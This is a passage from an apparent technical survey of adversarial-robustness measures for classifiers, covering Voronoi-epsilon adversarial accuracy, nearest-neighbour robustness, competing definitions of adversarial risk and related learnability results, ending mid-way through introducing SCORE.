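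Real graphs have no known class model, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for similar behaviour. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the median GCN prediction for a paper with a single edge stayed the same after more than ten edge changes. On the synthetic graphs, when the edges mattered for the class, the most probable class changed after, on average, at most as many edge changes as the node had edges. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most robust quarter of the Cora-ML predictions are over-robust, but they could not measure how many are without a reference classifier.

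## Genuine adversarial accuracy and the Voronoi-epsilon adversary

Gosch and colleagues could separate real changes of class from harmless ones because they had written the rule that generated their graphs. Images have no such rule, and asking people about every altered image is slow. Kim and colleagues instead use the dataset to limit the attacker. In their measure, an altered image must stay closer to the original than to any other image in the dataset, so no attack can turn one data point into another.

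In May 2020, Kim's *Proper measure for adversarial robustness* introduced genuine adversarial accuracy to address both failures of the standard measure. According to Kim, it neither conflicts with clean accuracy nor favours classifiers with invariance-based adversarial examples. Under this measure, the most robust classifier for a given dataset and distance is the 1-NN classifier, which gives any input the label of the nearest stored data point.

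Kim, Parviainen and Malde then replaced this measure with Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy. They presented it at an ICLR workshop in 2021 and published the peer-reviewed version in January 2023, in the proceedings of the Northern Lights Deep Learning Workshop. They still claim that the measure does not conflict with clean accuracy and that the 1-NN classifier has a special role. They no longer claim that the measure avoids favouring invariance-based adversarial examples, and the MNIST evidence below suggests that the new measure does favour them.

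### The attacker's region

The Voronoi cell of a data point *x* contains every location that is closer to *x* than to any other data point. For a finite dataset *X* and a distance *d*,

$$Vor(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') < d(x_i,x') \text{ for every other data point } x_i \in X\}.$$

The attacker must stay in this cell and also within the budget:

$$R_{Vor}(\varepsilon;x) = Vor(x) \cap B(x,\varepsilon).$$

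Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy is the share of data points that the classifier gets right everywhere in this region. With *N* data points,

$$a_{Vor}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}(f(x^*)=c_x), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{x'\in R_{Vor}(\varepsilon;x)} L(x',c_x).$$

The loss has a maximum over the cell because it depends only on the predicted class, and there are finitely many classes. A function that takes infinitely many values might not have one, because the cell excludes its boundary.

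Only one data point can be strictly closest to a given location, so neither the cells nor the attackers' regions overlap. A clean data point therefore never lies in another's region. Provided only that each data point has a single class, a classifier can be correct at every data point and throughout every region, whatever the budget.

To show why large budgets matter, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ghiasi and colleagues fooled networks with certified robustness, using perturbations that were large in an $\ell_p$ norm but hardly changed what the image showed. The definition keeps the ball so that one can still examine how robustness declines as the budget grows.

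Voronoi cells separate all points, which is stricter than necessary because conflicts arise only between points of different classes. Separating points of the same class also affects the score. Suppose two class-A points lie at 0 and 1 on a line, the budget is 0.9, and a classifier is wrong only at 0.8. In the standard measure, an attacker can reach 0.8 from both points, so standard adversarial accuracy is 0%. In the Voronoi measure, an attacker can reach 0.8 only from 1, so the score is 50%. If a third class-A point is added at 0.7, the location 0.8 falls in that point's cell, and the same classifier's Voronoi score rises to 67% while its standard score stays at 0%.

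### Small budgets

If the budget is small enough, the cell imposes no restriction and the new measure equals the old one. Let $d_{min}$ be the smallest distance between any two data points. Then

$$a_{Vor}(\varepsilon) = a_{std}(\varepsilon) \quad\text{whenever } \varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}d_{min}.$$

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Take any location *x′* within ε of *x*, and any other data point $x_i$. The distance from *x* to $x_i$ is more than 2ε, and going there by way of *x′* cannot be shorter, so

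$$d(x',x_i) \;\ge\; d(x,x_i) - d(x,x') \;>\; 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon \;\ge\; d(x,x').$$

Every point in the ball is therefore closer to *x* than to any other data point, so the ball lies inside the Voronoi cell of *x* and both attackers can search the same region.

The condition also covers pairs of the same class, so two nearly identical photographs of one dog make $d_{min}$ tiny. If we require only that points of different classes be more than 2ε apart, a perfect Voronoi score at ε still implies a perfect standard score, apart from locations with a tie for the nearest data point. For any location within ε of *x*, the nearest data point is also within ε of that location, and hence within 2ε of *x*, so it has the same class as *x*. A classifier with a perfect Voronoi score must give the location that class. A perfect standard score always implies a perfect Voronoi score,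 because the Voronoi region lies within the ball.

Apart from a few faulty images, the four training sets that Yang and colleagues measured meet this condition at the usual budgets. The same classifier is therefore ideal under both measures on these sets, and the Voronoi measure has no conflict to remove.

### Large budgets and the 1-NN classifier

As the budget grows, each region expands until it fills the whole cell. Kim and colleagues define global Voronoi-epsilon robustness as the limit

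$$a_{global} = \lim_{\varepsilon\to\infty} a_{Vor}(\varepsilon),$$

and they prove that the 1-NN classifier attains the highest possible value. It is also the only classifier to do so, if one disregards the boundaries between cells, where the nearest data point is not unique.

A 1-NN classifier reaches the maximum because every point in the region of *x* has *x* as its single nearest data point and therefore gets the label $c_x$. No attack succeeds, so the Voronoi score is 100% for every ε, and the limit is also 100%.

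To prove uniqueness, take any classifier *f* whose limit is also 100%. A larger budget ε enlarges each region, so the score never rises as ε grows. A score below 100% at any budget would therefore keep the limit below 100%, so *f* must score 100% at every budget. Because the score is an average over finitely many data points, *f* must succeed at each of them, returning $c_x$ throughout each region. Any location *x′* that is not on a boundary lies in the cell of some data point *x*, and a budget equal to the distance between them puts *x′* in the attacker's region. Therefore *f* returns $c_x$ at *x′*, as 1-NN does.

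How much the boundary exception leaves out depends on the norm. With straight-line distance, the locations equally far from two points in a plane form a line, which has no area, but with $\ell_\infty$ distance they can fill whole regions. For example, (0, 0) and (2, 0) are both at $\ell_\infty$ distance 5 from (0.5, 5), (1, 5) and (1.5, 5), because the vertical difference of 5 is the largest in each case. The measure tests none of these locations, at any budget. Kim and colleagues note that data points almost never fall on a boundary, but only for $\ell_p$ norms with *p* strictly between 1 and infinity, which excludes the $\ell_\infty$ norm used in the main robustness benchmarks. An image stored with 256 brightness levels has only 256 possible $\ell_\infty$ distances from other such images, so ties among tens of thousands of training images are likely to be common.

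By the theorem, Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy is the share of data points for which a classifier agrees with 1-NN throughout the surrounding region. The standard measure is identical at small budgets, so Kim and colleagues conclude that many defences trained at small budgets imitate 1-NN near the data without their designers realising it. They suggest that this may help explain why robust networks often generalise poorly.

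Kim's doctoral thesis, *On the Significance of Distance in Machine Learning*, gives some support for a link of this kind. In robustly trained networks, distances between internal representations resemble distances between the raw inputs more closely than they do in ordinary networks. But a network can agree with 1-NN inside small balls around the training images and still differ from it almost anywhere else. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, 1-NN with $\ell_\infty$ distance classified only 21.08% of MNIST test images correctly, so an accurate network must disagree with it on most test images, even if the two agree near every training image.

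### Bounds from a few nearest neighbours

Taken literally, the definition requires comparing each candidate location with every other data point, which on MNIST means 59,999 comparisons at each step of an attack. But only data points within 2ε of *x* need to be checked. By the same triangle inequality as before, a point farther away cannot be closer than *x* to any location in the ball around *x*.

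Each of these neighbours removes the part of the ball that is at least as close to it as to *x*. Write $HS(x,x_i)$ for the set of locations closer to *x* than to $x_i$. With straight-line distance, squaring both sides of $\|x'-x\|_2 < \|x'-x_i\|_2$ cancels the quadratic term in *x′* and leaves a linear condition,

$$(x_i - x)\cdot x' \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x_i\|_2^2 - \|x\|_2^2\big),$$

so $HS(x,x_i)$ is everything on one side of a flat surface halfway between the two points. An attack like PGD can handle such a condition without much difficulty.

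At a large budget there may still be too many neighbours within 2ε. One can then compare only the nearest *m* of them and bound the score from both sides. Number the neighbours $x_2, x_3, \dots$ in order of distance from *x*, so that $x_{m+2}$ is the first one left out, and let τ be a tiny positive number. If ε is at least half the distance to $x_{m+2}$, then

$$B\big(x,\tfrac{1}{2}d(x,x_{m+2})-\tau\big)\cap\bigcap_{i=2}^{m+1}HS(x,x_i) \;\subset\; R_{Vor}(\varepsilon;x) \;\subset\; B(x,\varepsilon)\cap\bigcap_{i=2}^{m+1}HS(x,x_i).$$

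The set on the left uses a ball so small that the omitted neighbours cannot reach into it, so all of it belongs to the true region. The set on the right ignores the omitted neighbours, so it may include locations that are closer to one of them. An attacker with more room does at least as much damage, which reverses the order for the scores:

$$a_{std}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; a_{outer}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; a_{Vor}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; a_{inner}(\varepsilon).$$

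Suppose the four nearest neighbours of *x* are at distances 2, 3, 5 and 6. At a budget of 1.2, only the neighbour at distance 2 matters, because the others are more than 2.4 away. At a budget of 2.8, the neighbours at 2, 3 and 5 matter. If we compare only the two nearest neighbours, the outer region is the ball of radius 2.8 with two cuts, and the inner region is a ball of radius just under 2.5 with the same two cuts.

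These inequalities assume that the attack finds the worst point in each region, but a real attack may miss it. Missing it in the inner region can only raise the score, which therefore remains a valid upper bound on the Voronoi measure. In the outer region, a miss may raise the score above the true Voronoi score, so a guaranteed lower bound requires a proof of robustness throughout that region.

### The points at 0 and 1

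The example with a class-A input at 0, which has probability 0.6, and a class-B input at 1 shows what the new measure changes. The cell of 0 is everything to the left of 0.5, and the cell of 1 is everything to the right. Below a budget of 0.5, the attacker's regions are the same intervals as before. From 0.5 upwards they are

$$[-\varepsilon,\; 0.5) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.5,\; 1+\varepsilon].$$

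The table compares three classifiers, weighting the two inputs by their probabilities. One classifier divides the line at 0.5, one divides it at 0.7, and one predicts A everywhere. Each cell gives standard adversarial accuracy, then Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides at 0.5 | 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
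| Divides at 0.7 (A up to and including 0.7) | 100% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 0% / 60% |
| Always A | 60% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |

At a budget of 1, the standard measure ranks the constant classifier first. The Voronoi measure ranks it below the midpoint classifier at every budget, which is surely the better ranking.

The measure also removes the conflict between clean and adversarial accuracy in the alternating-intervals example of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose each of the ten intervals is divided into 100 segments of length 0.001, with one data point in the middle of each segment. At a budget of 0.1, the Bayes classifier, which classifies every input correctly, has a standard adversarial accuracy of 0%. Its Voronoi score is 100% if it extends the first and last classes outwards, because the two end points then cause no errors and every other point's cell lies inside a single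 interval.

The drawback is that the attacker, despite a nominal budget of 0.1, can move most points by less than 0.0005 before another data point is closer. The score is then nearly the same as clean accuracy. With 100,000 data points, the attacker could hardly move them at all.

Two datasets with the same budget can therefore test a classifier very differently. The effect is weaker in high dimensions, because halving the typical spacing of data spread over *k* dimensions takes about $2^k$ times as many points, or 1,024 times in ten dimensions. Still, Voronoi scores from datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

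### Accuracy on new data

Kim and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover generalisation. The conflict with clean accuracy disappears on the data points that define the Voronoi cells, but it can return on new points from the same distribution.

For example, suppose class-A inputs occur only on a long horizontal line at height 0, and class-B inputs only on a parallel line at height 0.8. Any point off these lines has the true class of the closer line. The dataset contains the A points (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and so on, and the B points (1, 0.8), (3, 0.8), (5, 0.8) and so on. A classifier that switches from A to B at height 0.4 classifies every possible input correctly.

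The closest two data points are about 1.28 apart, so at a straight-line budget of 0.5 the Voronoi measure equals the standard one. The attacker can move (0, 0) straight up to (0, 0.5), which is closer to the B line. The true class there is B, and the perfect classifier labels it B. But the nearest data point is still (0, 0), so the measure counts this label as an error. The same attack works on every data point, so the perfect classifier scores 0%.

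The 1-NN classifier scores 100% at every budget, but it misclassifies some new inputs. The location (1, 0) is on the A line, but 1-NN labels it B because the nearest A point is 1 away and the B point above it is only 0.8 away. It makes this mistake wherever the A line is within 0.18 of a B point's horizontal position, which is 0.36 out of every 2 units, and it makes the corresponding mistake on the B line. If new inputs are spread evenly, its accuracy on them is 82%.

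| | Switches at height 0.4 | 1-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the dataset | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new inputs | 100% | 82% |
| Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy at 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

With a budget of 0.5, a classifier other than 1-NN could still have both a perfect Voronoi score and perfect accuracy on new inputs. No classifier can once the budget reaches 0.82, because the attacker can then reach every point on the two lines that 1-NN misclassifies, and a perfect Voronoi score requires giving the same wrong answers there.

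The example requires data that are sparse compared with the gap between the classes. If the points were 0.2 units apart, 1-NN would label every input on both lines correctly, and the conflict with accuracy on new inputs would disappear. Even 50,000 photographs are sparse in their high-dimensional space, and the low test accuracy of 1-NN on MNIST suggests that the sparse case is the realistic one for $\ell_\infty$ distance.

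### Class changes with no sample of the new class nearby

The Voronoi measure gives an altered input the label of the nearest data point, even if the input's true class has changed. If an attacker redraws an 8 as a 3 but the dataset has no 3 close to the redrawn image, the measure still counts 8 as the correct answer.

The MNIST experiments show how often this could happen. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance that Yang and colleagues found between a test image and a training image with a different label is 0.812. Tramèr and colleagues altered test images by at most 0.4. By the triangle inequality, each altered image is at least

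$$0.812 - 0.4 = 0.412$$

away from every training image with a different label, and at most 0.4 from its original. Suppose one builds the cells from the training images together with the test image under attack. The nearest data point to the altered image then always has the old label, and so 1-NN always gives the old label. Yet people saw a different digit in 88% of the handmade images at this budget.

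Nearly all of these images most likely lie in the cell of their original. For those images, the measure, like the standard one, counts a classifier as correct if it outputs the old digit and wrong if it outputs the digit people now see. If another training image with the old label is closer, the altered image falls outside the cell and the measure ignores it. Either way, a classifier gets no credit for recognizing the new digit. This is an inference from two separate sets of measurements. It uses $\ell_\infty$ distance and training data without shifted or rotated digits, and cells based on another distance could give a different result.

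So the new measure rules out only attacks that end up closer to another data point than to the original. This removes the conflict with clean accuracy on the dataset. But the measure does not account for changes of class close to the original image, and an overly robust model can still get a perfect score.

Kim and colleagues cite as an advantage that their measure needs no reference model, meaning an external classifier that decides the correct label at the altered point. This is strictly true, but their own theorem shows that 1-NN serves as the reference model, so choosing a dataset and distance replaces choosing a classifier. An aligned distance would make the measure sound, but finding one is as hard as solving the classification task.

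### Voronoi cells in training

The Voronoi-cell part of the definition comes from a training method. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) studies the geometry of adversarial examples when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside a high-dimensional space. It emphasises codimension, the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the surface. A curve in a plane has codimension 1. If images in a 3,072-dimensional space lay on a ten-dimensional surface, the codimension would be 3,062, and an attacker would have that many independent directions off the surface.

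Their method replaces the ball in adversarial training with the Voronoi cell, without any limit on distance:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in Vor(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The shape of the cells suits data of this kind. If points are spaced 0.1 apart along a horizontal line in the plane, the cell of each interior point is a vertical strip, 0.1 wide and infinitely tall. The attacker can move any distance off the line but only 0.05 along it, where the class may change. A ball allows the same distance in every direction, so balls of radius 0.05 would leave most of the plane without any training examples, while a ball of radius 1 would cover about ten neighbours on each side, possibly including some of another class. Using cells also removes the need to choose a budget.

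The 1-NN theorem implies that a network that fully met this objective, making no errors anywhere in any cell, would be the 1-NN classifier, with all its mistakes on new data. A network could be more accurate than 1-NN only if it did not fully meet the objective, for example because PGD does not search the remote parts of a cell. Kim and colleagues use the cells only for measurement and add the ball, which limits how far from the data a classifier must agree with 1-NN.

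### How accurate and robust nearest-neighbour classifiers are

The value of a measure that ranks 1-NN first depends partly on how good 1-NN is. For any input, one can calculate a distance within which its prediction is certain not to change. Let $d_{same}$ be the distance from the input to the nearest stored point with the predicted label, and $d_{other}$ the distance to the nearest one with any other label. As with Yang and colleagues' distance-based classifier, a perturbation of size *s* changes each distance by at most *s*, so the prediction stays the same if

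$$s < \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{other} - d_{same}).$$

For a training image, $d_{same}$ is 0, so the guaranteed radius is half the distance to the nearest image of another class. On MNIST, this radius is more than 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$ distance for every training image, so 1-NN has 100% adversarial accuracy on the training set at a budget of 0.3. For a test image, $d_{same}$ is usually almost as large as $d_{other}$, so the guaranteed radius is small, and the prediction is often wrong even without a perturbation. Adversarial accuracy on test images cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 21.08% at any budget.

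Other distances and more neighbours work far better on MNIST. In *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin (2019) tested a classifier that takes a vote among the 75 nearest training images by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two image vectors and ignores their lengths. The classifier's clean accuracy was 95.74%.

Gradient-based attacks don't work directly on such a classifier, because whether a training image is among the nearest neighbours is a yes-or-no condition with no useful gradient. Sitawarin replaces this condition with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the distance passes a threshold. The resulting attack reduced accuracy to 9.89%, with perturbations of average $\ell_2$ size 6.565. Another attack, the mean attack, reduced it to 5.89%, with an average size of 8.611.

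These figures are far worse than the 95.74%, but the perturbations are very large. A distance of 6.565 is equivalent to switching 43 pixels from fully off to fully on, and 8.611 to switching 74. Sitawarin notes that most of the changes were visible or altered the meaning of the image, so some of the changed predictions may have been correct. The results show that large enough perturbations can defeat the classifier, but not how well it would perform at the $\ell_2$ budget of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST.

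On easier tasks, plain 1-NN can even beat adversarial training. It had a higher average adversarial accuracy than TRADES, an adversarial training method, on 135 two-class problems from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), which together have 135 pairs of classes. This does not imply that 1-NN would do well on the full datasets, because distinguishing two classes is much easier than distinguishing ten, and guessing between two already gives 50% clean accuracy. However, 1-NN is likely to keep the advantage that it is not trained against any particular type of perturbation, whereas adversarial training mostly protects against the type used in training.

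More data does not necessarily make 1-NN robust. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) studies classifiers that take a vote among the *k* nearest points, as the training set grows without limit. In regions where an input can have more than one label, neither 1-NN nor *k*-NN with any other fixed *k* is robust, even in the limit.

Suppose each input in a region has an 80% chance of belonging to class A and a 20% chance of belonging to class B. As the training set grows, the nearest B point gets closer to every location in the region, so an ever smaller perturbation is enough to change the 1-NN prediction. With three neighbours, B still wins about 10% of the votes, and an attacker only needs to find the nearest place where it does. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* proves that robustness approaches that of the Bayes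 classifier only if the number of neighbours, *k*, grows fast enough with the size of the training set. Much slower growth is enough for good clean accuracy, but the values of *k* required for robustness are too large to be practical.

The Voronoi measure does not capture this fragility. As long as each training point has one label, 1-NN scores 100% on the sample from this region, because every attack must stay closer to its original point than to any other training point. The Bayes classifier, which always predicts A there, scores about 80% because it disagrees with the labels of the B points. On new inputs, however, the Bayes classifier is right 80% of the time and 1-NN only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), because 1-NN is right only when the new input and its nearest neighbour have the same label.

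*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* addresses this by running 1-NN on a modified training set. In the region above, for example, deleting the scattered B points would leave a classifier that always predicts A. For distributions with certain properties, the modified classifier is provably more robust than standard 1-NN when the sample is large. In tests on three datasets against several popular attacks, it performed better than or about as well as both standard nearest neighbours and nearest neighbours with adversarial training. But if its predictions differ from those of standard 1-NN anywhere off the cell boundaries, the uniqueness theorem implies that its global Voronoi-epsilon robustness on the original data is below 100%, so it ranks below standard 1-NN on this measure.

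## Measures that ask for the correct label at the perturbed point

The Voronoi measure limits which perturbed points the attacker may use, while another family of measures allows the whole ε-ball and changes what counts as an error inside it. The purest version requires the classifier to return the true class of the perturbed input, even if it differs from the class of the original. This removes both faults of standard adversarial accuracy, but it requires true labels for inputs that nobody has labelled.

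### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with the prediction at the altered input *x′*. Write *f* for the classifier and *c*(*x*) for the true class of *x*. An attack on *x* succeeds if the ball contains an *x′* with

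$$\begin{aligned} f(x') &\neq f(x) && \text{(prediction change)},\\ f(x') &\neq c(x) && \text{(corrupted instance)},\\ f(x') &\neq c(x') && \text{(error region)}. \end{aligned}$$

In the corrupted-instance definition, *x′* is a damaged copy of *x*, and the classifier must output the true class of *x*. Standard adversarial accuracy uses this definition. It agrees with the error-region definition if the true class never changes inside the ball. If the classifier is also right on every clean input, all three definitions agree.

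Suppose inputs lie on a line, and the true class is A below 0 and B above it. The attacker starts at −0.3, in class A, and has a budget of 0.5. The ball runs from −0.8 to 0.2, so it includes some points in class B. The table shows which of four classifiers make an error under each definition.

| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches from A to B at 0 (always right) | error | error | no error |
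| Switches at −0.2 (too early) | error | error | error |
| Switches at 0.3 (too late) | no error | no error | error |
| Always B | no error | error | error |

The classifier that switches too early predicts B at −0.1, where the class is still A. This is a sensitivity error, and all three definitions count it. The classifier that switches too late predicts A at 0.1, where the class is B. This is an invariance error, and only the error-region definition counts it. That definition is also the only one that counts no errors for the perfect classifier.

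On MNIST, the score depends heavily on the definition. The certified network that Tramèr and colleagues tested must misclassify an altered version of at least 75% of test images at a budget of 0.4, so its accuracy under the error-region definition is at most about 25%. That estimate comes from only 50 handmade images, but allowing for sampling error raises the upper bound only to about 37%. A classifier that always agreed with people would score 100% under the error-region definition and at most about 12% on the standard measure.

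Diochnos and colleagues found a similar gap for monotone conjunctions, a much simpler kind of classifier that outputs "yes" only if every bit in a chosen set is 1. Their learning algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 input bits to be 1, and drops a bit whenever that bit is 0 in a positive example. When the true rule uses 20 bits, only about one random input in a million is positive. The training set almost never contains one, so the algorithm keeps the 100-bit rule, which outputs "no" on almost every input.

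An attacker must switch on about 50 bits to make the learned rule answer "yes", so it looks very robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But switching on about 10 bits is enough to satisfy the true rule, and the learned rule still answers "no", which makes it overly robust. Its average distance to an error is therefore about 10 bits under the error-region definition.

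### How few changes reach an error

Robustness is still hard to achieve when it is measured with the correct labels. Suppose the inputs are *n* random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for any task and any such classifier, if *n* is large, an attacker can reach an error from half of all inputs by changing about 1.17√*n* bits. Twice as many changes are enough for 99% of inputs. With 10,000 bits, that means changing about 117 bits for half of the inputs and 234 for 99%.

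The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which sets have the fewest points close to them. Among sets of a given size, these are Hamming balls, such as the set of all inputs with fewer than some number of ones. An error region of this shape is therefore the hardest for an attacker to reach. The number of ones has mean *n*/2 and standard deviation √*n*/2, and the lowest 1% of inputs are at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. An input with *n*/2 ones is thus 2.33 × √*n*/2 ≈ 1.17√*n* changes away from the error region, and half of all inputs are at least as close. In general, raising the error from μ to μ′ takes about

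$$r \approx \tfrac{\sqrt n}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\big)$$

changes. A lower clean error helps surprisingly little. At one error in a million, reaching an error from half of all inputs takes about 2.38√*n* changes, only twice as many as at 1%.

A perfect classifier has no error region, so the theorem does not apply to it. Diochnos and colleagues also note that no known bound of this kind covers the distribution of images. Because the attacker's changes may alter the true class, the error can be either a changed label when the true class stays the same or an unchanged label when the true class changes.

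### What a learner can guarantee

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, ask which of these definitions a learning algorithm can satisfy. They use the names constant-in-the-ball for the corrupted-instance definition and exact-in-the-ball for the error-region one. If the attacker may change up to ρ bits, the two risks are

$$\begin{aligned} R^C_\rho(f,c) &= P\big(\exists z\in B(x,\rho): f(z)\neq c(x)\big),\\ R^E_\rho(f,c) &= P\big(\exists z\in B(x,\rho): f(z)\neq c(z)\big). \end{aligned}$$

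Constant-in-the-ball risk is practical because evaluating it requires no labels beyond those in the sample. However, the true rule itself can score badly. Gourdeau (2023) proves in her thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, that when the inputs are uniformly random bits, the true rule is a monotone conjunction and the attacker may change one bit, always answering "no" has a lower risk than the true rule.

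A rule that answers "yes" only when three particular bits are on does so for 1/8 of inputs, and the attacker can change each of these answers to "no" by switching off one of the bits. For another 3/8 of inputs, exactly one of the three bits is off, and the attacker can change the answer to "yes" by switching it on. The true rule's risk is therefore 50%, while the constant answer "no" has a risk of 12.5%.

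Exact-in-the-ball risk is always zero for the true rule, but a learner may be unable to find that rule. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every input that occurs, and the true rule copies either bit 1 or bit 2. Both rules give the same label to every example, so a learner cannot tell them apart even with unlimited data. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any classifier is wrong on that input under one of them. The classifier's risk is therefore at least 50% under at least one of the two rules.

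Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every nontrivial set of candidate rules. A set is trivial if it contains only one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input. No algorithm can efficiently learn a nontrivial set for all data distributions, even against an attacker who can change only one bit.

Uniformly random inputs help only against weak attackers. Suppose two conjunctions each require 40 bits to be on and have none of those bits in common. A random input satisfies either one with probability about two in a trillion, so a million examples will almost certainly all be negative, and a learner can't tell from them which rule is true. Yet in more than half of all inputs, at least 20 of a given rule's 40 bits are already on, so an attacker who can change 20 bits can satisfy that rule but not the other.

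Gourdeau and colleagues show that monotone conjunctions are efficiently learnable if the attacker's budget $\rho$ grows no faster than $\log n$ and neighbouring inputs have similar probabilities. If the budget grows faster, they are not efficiently learnable, even when inputs are uniformly distributed. According to Gourdeau, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $2^\rho$.

Letting the learner ask for the labels of individual points near its training examples does not remove this exponential growth. Gourdeau gets positive results for all distributions by assuming a stronger source of information, one that checks whether the classifier and the true rule agree everywhere within a given radius of a training example and returns a counterexample if they do not. The radius must equal the attacker's budget, because many sets of rules cannot be learned with any smaller radius. For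 photographs, such a source would have to check every image within that radius.

### Keeping the label of a reference classifier

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, make a smaller change to the standard definition. They choose a reference classifier *g*, such as human vision, and allow only perturbations that leave its label unchanged:

$$R_{adv}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)\big) - \mathbf{1}\big(f(x)\neq g(x)\big)\Big].$$

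The subtraction excludes inputs on which *f* disagrees with *g* before any attack. The clean error, *R*(*f*), counts those inputs instead, and training minimises the weighted sum $R(f) + \lambda R_{adv}(f)$.

Their main theorem is that if *g* is a Bayes classifier and *f* can be any function, every minimiser of this sum is a Bayes classifier, for any λ of 0 or more. The reference classifier *g* has the lowest possible clean error, and its adversarial risk is 0 because no permitted perturbation changes its label. Adversarial risk is never negative, since the attacker may leave the input alone, so any function with a higher clean error has a higher sum. Minimising the sum therefore no longer conflicts with clean accuracy. The result also holds for the logistic loss used in training if the class probabilities stay at least some fixed distance from 1/2.

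Suggala and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the conflict to disappear under the standard definition, which they call the margin condition. Some Bayes classifier must keep its prediction constant within ε of every input, except for a set of inputs with probability zero. To test this, they drew inputs from two squares separated by a gap of 2 and gave each input the label of its square with probability 0.7. A linear classifier trained under the standard definition had the lowest possible clean error, 30%, at every $\ell_\infty$ budget up to 1, half the gap. At larger budgets, the error could rise, but only when λ was large.

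They also prove that without the margin condition, minimisers are no longer Bayes classifiers once λ is large enough. In the example of two inputs at 0 and 1, the margin condition fails above ε = 0.5, but minimising standard robust error lowered clean accuracy only at budgets of 1 or more. The new objective can lower it at smaller budgets because its robustness term subtracts clean error. At ε = 0.7, a classifier that is right at both inputs can be robust only at the more common one, so its robustness penalty is 0.4λ. A constant classifier has a clean error of 0.4 but no robustness penalty, because the penalty doesn't count inputs that are already misclassified. The constant classifier therefore has the lower total if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, the total is the standard robust error, and the two classifiers tie.

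In 2018, Suggala and colleagues left open whether CIFAR-10 meets the condition at the usual perturbation budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misread some attacked images, which suggests that a few per cent of test images violate the condition at 8/255, if we treat human judgement as the Bayes classifier.

This definition does not detect invariance errors. On the line where the true class changes at 0, it assigns an error only to the classifier that switches too early. The perfect classifier correctly gets no error, but neither does the one that switches too late, because the attacker is not allowed to cross 0. The clean-error term also misses such mistakes if they occur only on altered inputs. On MNIST, an overly robust network with perfect clean accuracy could therefore minimise the whole sum.

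Minimising clean error alone also yields a Bayes classifier, but Suggala and colleagues show that this isn't enough for robustness. In their example, only a few of many features vary and the rest are always 0. The weights on the constant features don't affect predictions on clean inputs, so many classifiers are equally accurate. Gradient descent leaves those weights at their random starting values, and an attacker can exploit them by changing the constant features. The resulting classifier has the best possible clean accuracy but an adversarial risk of at least 95%, even at a perturbation budget that shrinks as more constant features are added.

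*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Jungeum Kim and Xiao Wang, 2022) restricts the attacker in a similar way. Its "sensible adversary" may not push an input across the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier. Against this attacker, the Bayes classifier is the most robust classifier for any number of classes. If it is right about an input, it is also right everywhere the attacker may move that input, so its adversarial error equals its clean error. No classifier can do better, because the Bayes classifier has the lowest possible clean error and adversarial error is never below clean error. In Zhang and colleagues' alternating intervals, for example, the attacker could not leave the interval it started in, and the Bayes classifier would have an adversarial accuracy of 100% instead of 0%.

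Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so Kim and Wang use the network being trained instead. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report high clean accuracy and robustness to various attacks. They also report that training did not collapse with small networks, although it had for Mądry and colleagues.

### SCORE

All of these definitions use a single label for each input. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, compare probabilities instead. Write *p*(*x*) for the true class probabilities at *x* and *q*(*x*) for the network's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 only if they are equal. The usual training objective for robustness compares the network's answer at the altered input with the truth at the original:

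$$R_{rob} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)\Big].$$

The self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, takes both at the altered input:

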